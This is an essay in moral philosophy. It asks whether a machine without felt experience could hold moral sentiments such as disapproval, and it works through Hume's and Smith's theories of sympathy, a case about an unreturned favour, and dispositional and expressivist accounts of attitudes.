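# Moral sentimentalism and machines: can observable dispositions take the place of feelings?

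## What sentimentalism claims and why machines are a problem for it

Moral sentimentalism is a family of philosophical views on which our sentiments explain what moral judgements are, what they are about, or how we come to know moral truths. The Earl of Shaftesbury, Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith developed its modern form in eighteenth-century Britain, in opposition to philosophers who traced morality to reason. A sentiment here is a non-cognitive state, such as approval, disapproval, desire or an emotional reaction, rather than a belief. *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the term broadly enough to include plans and even dispositions to have emotions and desires.

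Whether a sentiment must be felt mattered little when the only candidates for moral judgement were humans, who do feel things. It matters more for machines. If moral judgement rests on sentiment, and sentiments must be felt, then a machine that feels nothing seems unable to think that anything is wrong, however sensible its verdicts sound. One way to avoid this conclusion is to identify a sentiment by what it disposes its bearer to do, regardless of how it feels.

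### Moving House

Kauppinen (2009), in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, gives an everyday example called Moving House. John recently moved to a new apartment, and his friend Paul carried his things. Now Paul is moving and asks John to return the favour. John has nothing more important to do, but he declines because he would rather stay at home and watch his new television, which Paul dragged up the stairs.

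Most people who hear this disapprove of John, even though his behaviour does them no harm. Kauppinen, following Hume and Smith, explains this by sympathy, in the old sense of coming to share what another person feels. We put ourselves in Paul's position and find that we would be angry.

This sentiment can't simply copy Paul's feelings, though. Suppose Paul had never helped John and the two were not especially close. Paul might still be annoyed by the refusal, and we might feel sorry for him, but we would hardly think John had done anything wrong. Or suppose Paul is so good-natured that he doesn't mind the refusal. We might still disapprove of John and think Paul would have been entitled to resent him. The sentiment seems to depend more on how John treated Paul than on how Paul reacted, and both Hume and Smith had theories of how we correct our initial sympathy to get this result.

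A moral rationalist would explain the case differently. Perhaps John is relying on a rule about favours that he could not accept if everyone followed it, and anyone who thinks it through can see this, whether or not they feel angry. Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, describes rationalists as finding the foundation of morality in the human capacity for reason, often the same capacity that gives us logic, mathematics or physics. He takes Immanuel Kant as the arch rationalist and Hume as the arch sentimentalist. Gill (2007), in *Moral rationalism vs. Moral sentimentalism*, recounts that the early rationalists Ralph Cudworth, Samuel Clarke and John Balguy favoured the comparison with mathematics, and he asks in his subtitle whether morality is more like maths or beauty.

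The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* sets out Hume's best-known argument against the rationalists. Moral judgements motivate us to act by themselves, and reasoning alone does not, so moral judgements cannot be conclusions of reason. Someone could work out that John owes Paul an afternoon's labour as coolly as they would work out a restaurant bill, but on Hume's view the calculation would not move anyone to act without some desire or sentiment. Hume still thought that a good deal of reasoning is usually needed to establish the facts of the case before sentiment determines the moral judgement.

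### Three claims under one name

"I am a sentimentalist" can mean several things, and the differences matter for machines.

Sentimentalists about moral judgement connect the thought that John acted wrongly with sentiments. On the most direct version, having that thought consists, at least in part, in having a negative sentiment towards what he did. On other versions, the thought is a belief about sentiments, such as the belief that refusals like John's tend to arouse disapproval. On a more modest, explanatory version, sentiments lead us to think as we do, whatever the thought itself consists in.

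A metaphysical sentimentalist holds that the wrongness of John's refusal depends in some way on how humans respond to it, much as rotten food is disgusting because of how we respond to it.

Epistemic sentimentalists hold that suitable sentiments play a central part in justifying or understanding the verdict on John. A person who felt nothing about Paul's situation would therefore be missing something that reasoning could not supply.

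According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, one can consistently hold any of these claims without the others. Rationalism divides similarly. The core theses discussed in *The many moral rationalisms* (2018) include that reason is the source of moral judgement, that practical reason constitutes moral requirements, and that we can know those requirements a priori (without relying on experience).

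Three more specific positions come up often:

- Expressivists hold that to call John's refusal wrong is to express disapproval of it, in the way that "the sun is shining" expresses a belief about the weather, and not to describe a moral fact.
- Dispositionalists about value hold that to call it wrong is to state a fact about our emotional dispositions, for example that an informed and impartial person would disapprove of it.
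- Fitting-attitude theorists hold that what counts is which responses a thing merits, whether or not anyone would have them: in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, a person is blameworthy just in case it is fitting to blame them.

Dispositionalism about value is easily confused with the dispositional proposal about machines, but a philosopher can accept either and reject the other. The first is a theory of what wrongness is, or of what we mean by "wrong", while the second is a theory of what disapproval is.

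### The argument against machines

An artificial moral agent is a machine designed or claimed to make moral judgements and act on them. Sparks points out in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that people in machine ethics often use "moral judgement" for any output with moral significance, such as a risk score, a medical diagnosis or a self-driving car's choice of action. A program can produce such outputs, and do a person great harm, without thinking anything right or wrong. Sparks keeps the term for judgements about what is right or good. He finds these odd because they resemble beliefs, in that we try to get them right, and also desires, in that they move us to act.

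Take moral judgement in Sparks's sense and add the claim that it consists in having a sentiment. The argument against machines then goes like this:

1. Moral judgement requires sentiments.
2. Sentiments require felt experience.
3. The machine has no felt experience.
4. So the machine makes no moral judgements.

Felt experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like to be in a state. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must also reject at least one premise.

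Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, discusses a shorter, related argument that he calls the naïve argument. It holds that having an emotion essentially involves the capacity to feel, and machines cannot feel, so machines cannot have emotions. He thinks this is the most common position on the subject. Adding premise 1 makes it an argument about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins came close to that argument in a 2018 critique of artificial moral agents. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, report them as holding that anyone who wants more than a safe machine wants one that cares for us and has feelings itself, and that only a human being can meet those requirements.

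Rationalists reject premise 1. If moral judgement comes from reason, a machine's ability to make moral judgements depends on whether it can reason in the right way, and its lack of feeling is irrelevant. Some sentimentalists can also reject premise 1. They can hold that to think John acted wrongly is to believe that impartial people would disapprove of what he did. On this view, the believer need not feel disapproval, so an unfeeling machine might hold the belief too, if machines can have beliefs at all.

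Anderson and Anderson take a similar position. They question whether having feelings is critical to behaving ethically, since people get carried away by their feelings and behave badly as a result. In their view, an ethical robot must recognise the feelings of the people around it and deal with them properly. This is a claim about ethical behaviour, so one could accept it and still doubt that the robot makes any judgements.

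Someone who thinks a machine could feel can still accept premise 3, which requires only that the machine in question does not feel. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) describe the controversy over whether sentience is possible in silicon as apparently permanent, and they designed their argument not to depend on the outcome. They define sentience as felt experience that is good or bad for the one who has it.

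That leaves premise 2, the link between sentiments and felt experience, and this is the one the dispositional proposal rejects.

### Behaviour, disposition, role and feeling

Everyday talk about the mind runs together four things that the proposal has to keep apart. Pain is the usual example.

Behaviour is what someone observably does, such as wincing or moaning. A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with the standard example of a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. The glass has this disposition even if nobody touches it for a century. Similarly, a person who is comfortable may be disposed to wince when burned.

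A state's functional role is wider, covering what typically causes the state, what it causes in turn, and how it interacts with other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account in which bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, and a desire for the pain to end. Pain also tends to cause wincing or moaning, unless a stronger desire prevents it. Felt experience refers to how a state feels, which in the case of pain is the hurting.

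A person in excruciating pain who has a strong motive to hide it might not wince, despite believing that something is wrong and badly wanting the pain to stop. Has this person lost the disposition to wince, or only suppressed it? Philosophers have a similar dispute about a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. Some think the glass is still disposed to break when struck, even though the wrapping would prevent it from breaking, and others think it lacks that disposition while wrapped.

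A skilled actor is the opposite case. The actor has trained to wince reliably on cue, and so has both the behaviour and a disposition to produce it, but feels no pain. No injury causes the wince, and the actor does not want anything to stop.

The hard case is an android with an internal state that fills the whole role of pain. Damage to its body causes the state, and the state causes the belief, the desire and the anxiety, and then the wince. Functionalists hold that a state is a pain because of the role it plays, so for them the android is in pain, whatever it is made of. Functionalists who say that the android also hurts will deny premise 3 for any machine with states like these. Those who say that the role is enough for pain, whether or not it hurts, are making the same claim about pain that the opponent of premise 2 makes about sentiments. Many philosophers find that claim very hard to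 believe about pain, where the hurting seems to be the main thing, but it may be easier to believe about disapproval of John.

### Rejecting the link between sentiment and feeling

One way to deny that sentiments require felt experience is to ask which part of an emotion is essential to it. Vaidya separates how an emotion feels, what it does to the body, and the attitude or judgement it involves, and he argues that the judgement is the essential part of anger. A machine with general intelligence that could make that judgement could therefore be angry. However, he thinks machines cannot have rage, because rage is essentially tied to a felt state.

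A sentimentalist can't simply adopt this view. If anger at John consists in judging that he has wronged Paul, then we can't use anger to explain what it is to judge that someone has done wrong. Kauppinen notes the same danger with guilt. The expressivist Allan Gibbard explains judgements of wrongness partly through guilt, and he acknowledges that his account would be circular if feeling guilty already involved thinking that one had done wrong.

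The dispositional proposal appears to avoid putting a moral judgement inside the sentiment. It is modelled on desire. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who ask whether an AI system without sentience could count as a person in John Rawls's political sense, point out that philosophers have explained desire through dispositions in two different ways. To desire something may mean being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, or it may mean being disposed to bring it about. Only the first account requires felt experience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar claim only that the need for feeling is one controversial view of desire among several.

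We face the same choice in defining disapproval. Disapproving of John's refusal might consist in a disposition to feel indignation when it comes to mind. Or it might consist in a disposition to criticise him for it, to take Paul's side if the two fall out, and to avoid treating one's own friends that way. A machine that feels nothing could not meet the first description, but the second does not obviously exclude it. So the proposal has to specify the relevant dispositions without including any disposition to feel.

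A machine would also have to do more than criticise John once, when somebody asks. Rawls distinguishes acting from principles of justice from merely acting in accordance with them, as people do who comply while it suits them and stand ready to defect. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar read this as a difference in how robust the disposition is, meaning what a person would do once compliance stopped being convenient. They see no obvious reason why a system without sentience could not have the robust kind. Applied to sentiments, the proposal is that a machine disapproves of what John did if it has the right standing tendencies and would keep them across a wide range of circumstances, including ones where siding with John would be advantageous. Someone who accepts this can agree with the rest of the argument against machines, that moral judgement requires sentiments and that the machine feels nothing,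 and still reject its conclusion.

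## Hume's account of moral judgement, step by step

Hume published *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739–40 and rewrote the part on morals as the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* in 1751. The *Treatise* has more of the psychology, though Hume spread it over several sections in different books. Scholars cite the *Treatise* by book, part and section, so 3.1.2 is Book 3, Part 1, Section 2.

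Hume divides the contents of the mind into impressions and ideas, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions* describes as roughly feeling and thinking. Impressions include sensations, passions and sentiments, and ideas are their fainter copies. Anger, for example, is an impression, while the thought of anger is an idea.

### From Paul's anger to our own

In section 3.3.1 of the Treatise, *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume holds that we cannot perceive another person's passion directly and must infer it from its causes or effects. The effects include the person's voice and gestures. As an example of inference from causes, Hume expects that seeing the instruments laid out and the irons heating for an operation would make him feel pity and terror before it began. In the case of Moving House, we might infer Paul's feelings from his clipped tone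 on the telephone, or from learning that John has turned him down.

At this stage we have only an idea of Paul's anger. Hume, in *Of the love of fame*, section 2.1.11, explains how this idea can turn into anger of our own. On his theory, an idea and the matching impression have the same parts and differ only in their force and vivacity, so an idea of anger that gains enough vivacity becomes "the very passion itself". The extra vivacity comes from our awareness of ourselves, which is always present and extremely lively. This vivacity spreads to whatever we connect with ourselves through resemblance, closeness, or cause and effect (which for Hume includes family ties). All human beings resemble one another in their passions, so we can sympathise even with strangers, and a shared language, country or temperament strengthens the sympathy.

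Part of Hume's evidence is that people of good family who lose their money often leave home and take menial work among strangers. He thinks they do this because contempt hurts most when it comes from people who are both related to us and nearby. After the move, their relatives are far away and their neighbours are not relatives, so contempt from either group hurts less. If people simply had an instinctive dislike of being despised, it should matter less who despised them.

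Hume uses "sympathy" to name this mechanism, not pity or any other feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* compares it to what we would now call empathy.

### From a shared feeling to a verdict on character

A person who has caught Paul's anger does not yet disapprove of John in Hume's sense, partly because Hume holds that an action matters morally only as a sign of some durable quality in the person. John's refusal suggests that he is the sort of person who accepts help and doesn't return it. We think of how such a person affects those around him, come to share their uneasiness, and so find the trait itself unpleasant to contemplate. More generally, Hume thinks we approve of traits that are useful or agreeable to the people who have them or to others, and disapprove of traits that are harmful or disagreeable.

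The unpleasantness also has to be of the right kind. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, section 3.1.2, Hume points out that good wine and good music both give us pleasure, yet nobody calls the wine harmonious. Moral approval is a distinctive pleasure too, and we feel it only when we consider a character "in general, without reference to our particular interest". If John's refusal annoys us because Paul will now ask us to carry the sofa, our annoyance is not moral disapproval. Hume admits that people often confuse the two, and that we usually think of an enemy as vicious. But he thinks a person with enough self-command can separate them, just as someone with a good ear can admit that an enemy sings well.

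Disapproval then gives rise to hatred, and hatred brings anger, which Hume describes in 3.3.1 as a desire that the hated person be miserable. So on Hume's account, disapproval has typical causes and typical effects as well as a feel.

### Correcting for distance and partiality

Hume raises an objection to his own account in 3.3.1. If our moral esteem comes from sympathy, it should weaken with distance as sympathy does, but apparently it does not. An English observer sympathises more with fellow countrymen than with foreigners, yet approves equally of the same qualities in China and in England.

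Hume replies that we learn to judge from "steady and general points of view". We do this because our positions differ and keep changing. If each of us judged people only as they appeared from where we stood, we would constantly contradict one another and our earlier selves, and could hardly hold a conversation. We correct what we see in a similar way. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't say that it has become less beautiful.

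Numbers can illustrate how the correction affects Moving House, though Hume used nothing like them. Suppose John gains 3 units of satisfaction by staying at home, and Paul loses 6 by having to move without help. An observer's sympathy gives each man a weight. The observer's overall feeling is John's gain times John's weight, minus Paul's loss times Paul's weight.

| Observer | Weight on John | Weight on Paul | Total |
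|---|---|---|---|
| John's friend | 1 | 0.2 | 3 − 1.2 = +1.8 |
| Paul's friend | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 − 6 = −5.4 |
| A reader in a distant country | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 |
| Anyone who weights them equally | 1 | 1 | 3 − 6 = −3 |

John's friend approves of the refusal, but would disapprove if she gave both men equal weight. The distant reader already disapproves, but only faintly. Distance lowers both weights in the same proportion, so it weakens the feeling without changing whether it is approval or disapproval. Partiality changes the ratio between the weights, and with these figures anyone who gives Paul less than half of John's weight will side with John. The distant reader therefore only needs to strengthen a weak disapproval, while John's friend has to reverse her verdict.

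Equal weights are a natural way to model Hume's remark that we do not consider whether the people affected are acquaintances or strangers. But the standpoint he describes is fairly local. We sympathise with the people who actually deal with the person we are judging, because only their interests and that person's own look the same to every observer. Sayre-McCord (2009), in *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, argues against turning this into the standpoint of a perfectly informed ideal observer. Ben-Moshe, in *Hume's General Point of View*, defends a modest ideal-observer theory, in which spectators construct the standpoint together after sympathising with people in the judged person's circles of influence.

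Scholars also disagree about how much authority the standpoint has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that it merely reduces everyone's feelings to the social average, though Hume seems to have wanted something more robust than social acceptance.

### Where adding up gains and losses goes wrong

The arithmetic gives the wrong answer in both earlier variations of the story. Suppose Paul never helped John. John still gains 3 by staying at home and Paul still loses 6, so the total is still −3, but our disapproval may well disappear. Now suppose Paul did help, but is so good-natured that he hardly minds the refusal and loses only 1. The total rises to +2, which implies approval, but we may still disapprove of John.

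Hume never proposed to judge a single act by adding up its results, but his work bears on each variation. His discussion of "virtue in rags" applies to the case of good-natured Paul. A generous man in a dungeon can't do anyone any good, but we still esteem him. Hume explains this by the imagination, which passes easily from a trait to its usual effects even when we know that something has blocked them. In the same way, we admire a well-planned house that no one will ever live in. Paul's good nature is lucky for John, but John's trait still tends to upset people. If we enter the usual loss from such a refusal instead of the actual loss, the figure goes back to 6 and the total to −3.

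The version in which Paul never helped is harder. Hume says we make allowance for some selfishness because it is inseparable from human nature. He could say that refusing a near-stranger shows only this ordinary selfishness, while refusing the man who carried your television up the stairs shows ingratitude, a worse trait with worse tendencies. Ingratitude may do wider damage, for instance by discouraging people from helping one another.

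Hume could also treat returning favours as he treats justice. He accepts that a single just act, such as a court's transfer of money from a poor man to a rich one, can do more harm than good. We approve of it because the whole system of justice is beneficial.

These replies may get the verdicts right, but they seem to explain our disapproval in a roundabout way. When we side with Paul, we are thinking about what John owes him, not about the general supply of favours.

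### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Smith published *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* in 1759. In *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment*, Sayre-McCord (2014) notes that people usually regard Smith's and Hume's accounts of moral thought as very similar, but thinks they differ in telling ways. The relevant difference here is in how sympathy works. For Hume, sympathy passes on the feelings we suppose other people to have. For Smith, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it works mainly by letting us imagine being in their place. Our feeling then depends more on their situation than on their mood, and we can compare what they feel with what someone in that situation ought to feel.

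An impartial spectator is an observer who does this without a personal stake or a special tie to either side. To judge John, we ask whether such a spectator would share Paul's resentment.

If Paul never helped John, the spectator imagines asking a slight acquaintance for an afternoon of heavy lifting and being refused. The spectator would be disappointed but would have no reason for resentment. Paul may be angry anyway, but the spectator would not share his anger. If Paul did help and doesn't mind the refusal, the spectator imagines having carried John's television and then being refused help because John would rather stay in and watch it. The spectator would resent this whatever Paul feels, because Paul's good nature doesn't change how John treated him.

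Smith therefore reaches both verdicts without a sum that measures how much Paul suffers, because the spectator considers whether Paul has something to resent.

Resentment also has a target, since Paul would resent John for refusing. *The Moral Sentiments in Hume and Adam Smith* (2022) judges that Hume gives a deficient account of how moral evaluations are directed at people or actions, but it credits his theory with capturing well the fact that we can think someone courageous or dishonest without having any goal or feeling any desire.

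Hume was not persuaded by Smith's account of sympathy. *Sympathy for Whom?* (2016) finds four objections to it in a letter from Hume to Smith, and argues that Smith's system can answer all four.

Another difficulty for Smith is that the spectator has to know when resentment is appropriate. If this means knowing that John has wronged Paul, Smith faces the same circularity that Gibbard faced with guilt. Kauppinen's modern theory, which builds on both Hume and Smith, has to avoid this circularity too.

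### Passages that favour a dispositional reading

Hume's and Smith's accounts both require sentiments. Hume wrote some things that suggest these sentiments have to be felt and others that suggest they don't.

Some of the evidence for the dispositional side comes from Hume's general point of view. He writes in 3.3.1 that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, "or at least" to correct our language when the sentiments are too stubborn to change. A loyal servant may arouse more affection in us than Marcus Brutus does in the history books, but we don't call the servant the better man, because we know that Brutus would arouse more affection if we were equally close to him. Hume says we likewise blame an ancient crime as much as a recent one in the neighbourhood because we know on reflection that it would excite equally strong disapproval if it were as near to us.

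John's friend could make this sort of correction. She still feels warmly towards John but says he behaved badly, meaning that she would disapprove if she were not his friend. Her verdict rests on a disposition rather than on anything she feels at the time.

However, this is a disposition to feel, so a machine that never feels anything would not have it. The machine could at most believe that humans would disapprove of John from the general point of view. Anyone who counts that belief as a moral judgement has given up the claim that moral judgement requires sentiments, rather than the claim that sentiments must be felt.

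Hume's remarks on calm passions come closer to what the dispositional proposal needs. He claims that reason alone never moves us to act, so he has to explain why it so often seems to. In *Of the influencing motives of the will* (section 2.3.3), he answers that we mistake certain quiet passions for reason. These passions are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". In *Of the causes of the violent passions* (section 2.3.4), he adds that a calm passion can be strong, since a passion that has become a settled principle of action may govern everything a person does, yet commonly produces no noticeable agitation.

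Hume lists resentment among the passions that can be calm. Someone who decided years ago to avoid people who take favours and never return them might never invite John, who is one of those people, yet feel no anger towards him. If we call that resentment, we are judging by the person's conduct.

Hume argues more directly from conduct in *Of the reason of animals* (section 1.3.16). Because animals' outward actions resemble ours, he says, we judge that their inner operations and the causes of those operations also resemble ours. He calls this a touchstone for theories of the mind, since a theory of any mental operation that humans and animals share must fit both. His example is a dog that infers its master's anger from his tone of voice and expects a beating.

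The section is about reason, but nothing obvious prevents a similar argument about sentiments, which would let us attribute inner states to creatures that cannot tell us about them. Someone who accepts Hume's reasoning about dogs, for example, could think it supports the claim that dogs feel anger. Even so, Hume infers the inner state from the behaviour rather than equating the two. The argument also depends on likeness of causes, so it is weaker when we know that a machine came to produce its behaviour in a very different way.

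Finally, Hume emphasises durable character. He equates virtue with the power of producing love or pride, and he holds that a generous man in a dungeon keeps his virtue even though he can never exercise it, much as a fragile glass stays fragile inside its packing. Hume clearly accepts dispositions that are never exercised. But these dispositions belong to the person we are judging, and a further argument is needed to show that our approval of him is also a disposition.

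### Passages that make morality felt

In section 3.1.2, on the other hand, Hume clearly identifies moral judgement with feeling. He writes that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of", and that "the very feeling constitutes our praise or admiration". He holds that in feeling that a character pleases us in a particular way, we already feel that it is virtuous, so we do not infer its virtue from our pleasure. He adds that we might overlook the feeling because it is often so soft and gentle that we confuse it with an idea.

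Hume makes similar claims about passions in general. In 3.3.1 he writes that each passion has a particular feeling, which makes up its "very nature". In section 2.2.1, *Of the object and causes of love and hatred*, he holds that nobody can define love or hatred, because each produces a simple impression with no parts, and that we know them well enough from common feeling and experience. A list of dispositions would be the kind of definition he thinks impossible.

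Hume begins section 3.3.1 with a claim that bears even more directly on machines. Without any pleasure or pain in what we feel or think about, he says, we would be "in a great measure" incapable of passion, action, desire or volition. That qualification leaves only a little room for a machine that has never felt pleasure or pain to be capable of any of these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* draws a related conclusion from his attack on rationalism, that purely rational beings without feelings, if there were any, could not understand the difference between virtue and vice.

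Hume's account also makes it hard to identify disapproval by what it makes people do. He observes that a badly designed house may displease me on its owner's behalf, though I would not give a shilling towards rebuilding it. A sentiment has to "touch the heart" before it controls our passions, but it can shape our taste without going further than the imagination. On this view, a person could sincerely disapprove of John and do nothing about it. A dispositional account can allow for this by including dispositions to say things, or to act when doing so would require little sacrifice. But it can't require that disapproval usually overrides self-interest, because Hume thinks that in humans it often doesn't.

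### How interpreters divide

Scholars disagree about what a moral judgement is for Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four main interpretations:

- A moral judgement is a feeling, or gives vent to one, and states no fact.
- It describes the feelings that the judge has, or would have from the common point of view.
- It attributes to a trait the power to cause approval or disapproval in a suitable spectator.
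- There are two states, a feeling of approval or disapproval and a separate moral belief. In Rachel Cohon's version, the belief is an idea copied from the feeling, much as we form beliefs about colour from seeing it.

The entry calls the third interpretation dispositional, but it is a version of dispositionalism about value and leaves open whether the spectator's approval is felt. All four interpretations give feelings some role.

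The dispute over calm passions matters more for machines. Qu's *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions* introduces it with a student who reluctantly revises for a test instead of going to a party. To her it feels as if passion is pulling her towards the party and reason is keeping her at her desk. Hume has to say that a calm passion is keeping her there, but if she can't detect one, he may have made it up to save his theory.

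Several interpreters avoid the problem by dropping the requirement that passions be felt. As Qu reports, Barry Stroud suggests that wanting something might be no more than being in a state that moves you to act when you come to believe the action will bring it about. John Bricke distinguishes desires from beliefs by their direction of fit, meaning that beliefs are meant to match the world and desires are meant to make the world match them. Michael Smith reads Hume as holding that calm passions have no felt character at all. Shaw takes them to be dispositions to have certain desires when thinking about the relevant objects. If these readings were right, Hume himself would have accepted passions that operate without being felt.

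Qu thinks that they are wrong about Hume, and the text seems to support him. Hume writes that calm passions produce "little emotion", which implies that they produce some. He thinks we mistake them for reason because the sensations are so similar, so calm passions must involve some sensation. Elsewhere in the Treatise, he says that we never need to suppose that our passions exist when we do not perceive them. *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul* reaches the compatible conclusion that we feel both calm and violent passions, and that violent ones differ by disrupting our usual ways of thinking.

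Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*, also casts doubt on the evidence from corrected language. On the usual reading, our moral sentiments vary with our sympathies and we correct for this when we judge. Chamberlain argues that, on Hume's own theory, these sentiments need no correction. When we think of a trait simply as a case of benevolence, the thought automatically produces a calm approval, equally strong whether the benevolent person lives in England or China. Our more violent feelings, such as love and gratitude, are the ones that vary. At least in the later *Enquiry*, taking up the common point of view means voicing the calm sentiment and leaving the others out.

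If so, John's friend has been calmly disapproving all along, despite her affection for him. Her verdict would then express a feeling, so it would not be an example of judgement without feeling. Chamberlain concedes that a few lines of the Treatise suggest the usual reading, and leaves open what Hume meant by them.

Hume therefore offers doubtful support for the view that sentiments need not be felt. Someone who holds that view can still reject Hume's position on this point and keep the rest of his account, as Michael Smith does when he presents his theory of desire as Humean only in spirit. But Qu objects to that move as well.

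If we define a desire as whatever sets our ends and moves us, then it is trivially true that desires move us. In the same way, if we define an egg-breaker as whatever breaks eggs, we can be certain that egg-breakers break eggs, but we haven't learned why any particular egg broke. A rationalist could accept this definition of desire and add that reason is a desire. Adding further properties to the definition doesn't help, because we can't know in advance that states with those properties move us. As Hume himself insisted, we have to discover causes by observation.

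Qu does not object to functional descriptions that we can test. Physicists describe the Higgs boson partly by its role in giving other particles mass, but also as a vibration of a certain field. If tiny fairies turned out to be giving particles their mass, no one would conclude that Higgs bosons were fairies, because fairies are not vibrations of that field.

Likewise, if a machine's disapproval of John is only its tendency to criticise him, we cannot explain the criticism by saying that the machine disapproves. A defender of the dispositional proposal needs a description of disapproval that covers more than the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and then has to find out whether anything in the machine fits that description.

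## Three ways to identify moral disapproval: by feeling, by role, by origin

Someone might dislike John's taste in wine, his business decisions and his refusal to help Paul, but think that only the refusal was morally wrong. A sentimentalist has to explain what makes her disapproval of the refusal moral, and can't do so by saying that she thinks it was wrong, because disapproval is supposed to explain that thought.

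Sentimentalists need a way to identify moral disapproval without relying on moral ideas. The philosopher Alexander Miller calls this the moral attitude problem, and it is most pressing for expressivists. Kauppinen distinguishes three ways to identify moral disapproval: by how it feels, by the role it plays in a person's mind, or by how it came about. A machine might fail one of these tests and pass another.

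### A special moral feeling

A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), identified moral disapproval by feeling. He held that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money". The word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror. If we generalise and say that stealing money is wrong, we state nothing true or false, as if we had written "Stealing money!!" with exclamation marks whose shape showed, by convention, that we were expressing "a special sort of moral disapproval".

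Ayer thought much the same was true of aesthetic statements. So for him, condemning a theft must differ from condemning a painting largely in the feeling the speaker expresses, though he added that ethical words also differ in the responses they are meant to provoke.

Moral disapproval is hard to identify by feeling because moral judgements don't seem to have any one feeling in common. A person may be furious about a bombing and weary of a colleague's lies, but feel little when she agrees that tax fraud is wrong. Kauppinen cites a model by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues that links contempt to offences against the community, anger to offences against individuals, and disgust to offences against a divine or natural order. If this is even roughly right, moral disapproval can feel like at least three different things. Hume's view that moral approval is a distinctive kind of pleasure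 faces a similar problem.

This objection supports the case for moral disapproval in machines less than it might seem to. It suggests that no special feeling separates moral disapproval from other kinds, but disapproval of any kind might still have to be felt. Similarly, having a heart doesn't distinguish cats from dogs, but both need one.

### Attitudes as dispositions

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is the best-known attempt to explain the mind through dispositions. Ryle focused on what people do and would do, so on his approach a tendency to criticise John and side with Paul could amount to disapproval of John.

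Ryle also distinguished between dispositions that are capacities to do something and those that are tendencies to do it, and the difference is important for machines. A program that will write an attack on John or a defence of him on request has the capacity to criticise him. But it has no particular tendency to do so, and disapproval seems to require such a tendency.

For a functionalist, learning about the refusal causes the disapproval, which might then combine with a belief that John will be at a party to produce a desire to stay at home. This partly answers Qu's worry about egg-breakers, because we can investigate whether some internal state really has these causes and effects. Neither Ryle's approach nor functionalism has to mention how disapproval feels.

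In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel drew on Ryle but added dispositions to have conscious experiences, which he does not think we can reduce to behaviour. He extended the theory to attitudes in general, including resentment and approval, in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012). He proposes that having an attitude mainly means matching a stereotype, which is the cluster of dispositions that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of that attitude. Personality traits seem to work this way. An extravert enjoys parties, talks a lot and takes the lead in company, and there is no further fact about whether she is an extravert.

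The stereotype of disapproving of John presumably includes criticising him, expecting him to let others down, feeling a flash of irritation when he boasts about his television, and feeling some satisfaction if he has to carry the next one himself. A person can match part of the stereotype and not the rest. Schwitzgebel describes Alfred, who owes much of his career to an older colleague. Alfred feels grateful when the colleague looks rumpled and insecure, and resentful when the colleague looks sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful, and thinks that once we have described the pattern there is nothing left to find out.

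Schwitzgebel treats unfeeling machines similarly. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he holds that an entity without conscious experience could at best be an in-between case of a believer. For practical purposes, he suggests the term "belief*", which requires the right behaviour and the right links between states but no experience. He expects people to find the asterisk hard to pronounce and eventually forget it.

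We could define "disapproval*" in the same way. An unfeeling machine might have it, but disapproval* probably differs from disapproval more than belief* differs from belief, because feelings seem much more central to resenting someone than to believing that Paris is the capital of France.

Some philosophers reject this approach. Moore and Botterill (2023) argue against it in the case of belief in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. The main rival view is that having an attitude consists in storing a representation that plays a certain part in thought. On that view, a machine's behaviour could be evidence of disapproval, but whether it disapproved would depend on whether it had such a representation.

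Jesse Prinz's *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) defines a sentiment as a disposition to have emotions. Someone who disapproves of breaking promises is disposed to feel angry when others break them and guilty when she does. This explains how she can disapprove of promise-breaking while she is asleep or thinking about something else. But a machine can have this disposition only if it can have emotions, so the definition doesn't settle whether a machine must feel anything in order to disapprove.

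### Blackburn's ladder and Gibbard's norms

Expressivists after Ayer mostly tried to define moral disapproval by its role. Simon Blackburn's simplest suggestion, which Kauppinen quotes, is that our values are the concerns we are also concerned to preserve. For example, most of us would refuse a pill that made us indifferent to cruelty, though a smoker might gladly take one that removed his craving for cigarettes.

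Blackburn also describes an "emotional ascent". At the bottom, I prefer that people return favours. Further up, I prefer that others share this preference. Further up still, I demand that they share it, and I turn against those who don't and perhaps against anyone who tolerates them. Blackburn thinks ethics begins around the point where we start making demands.

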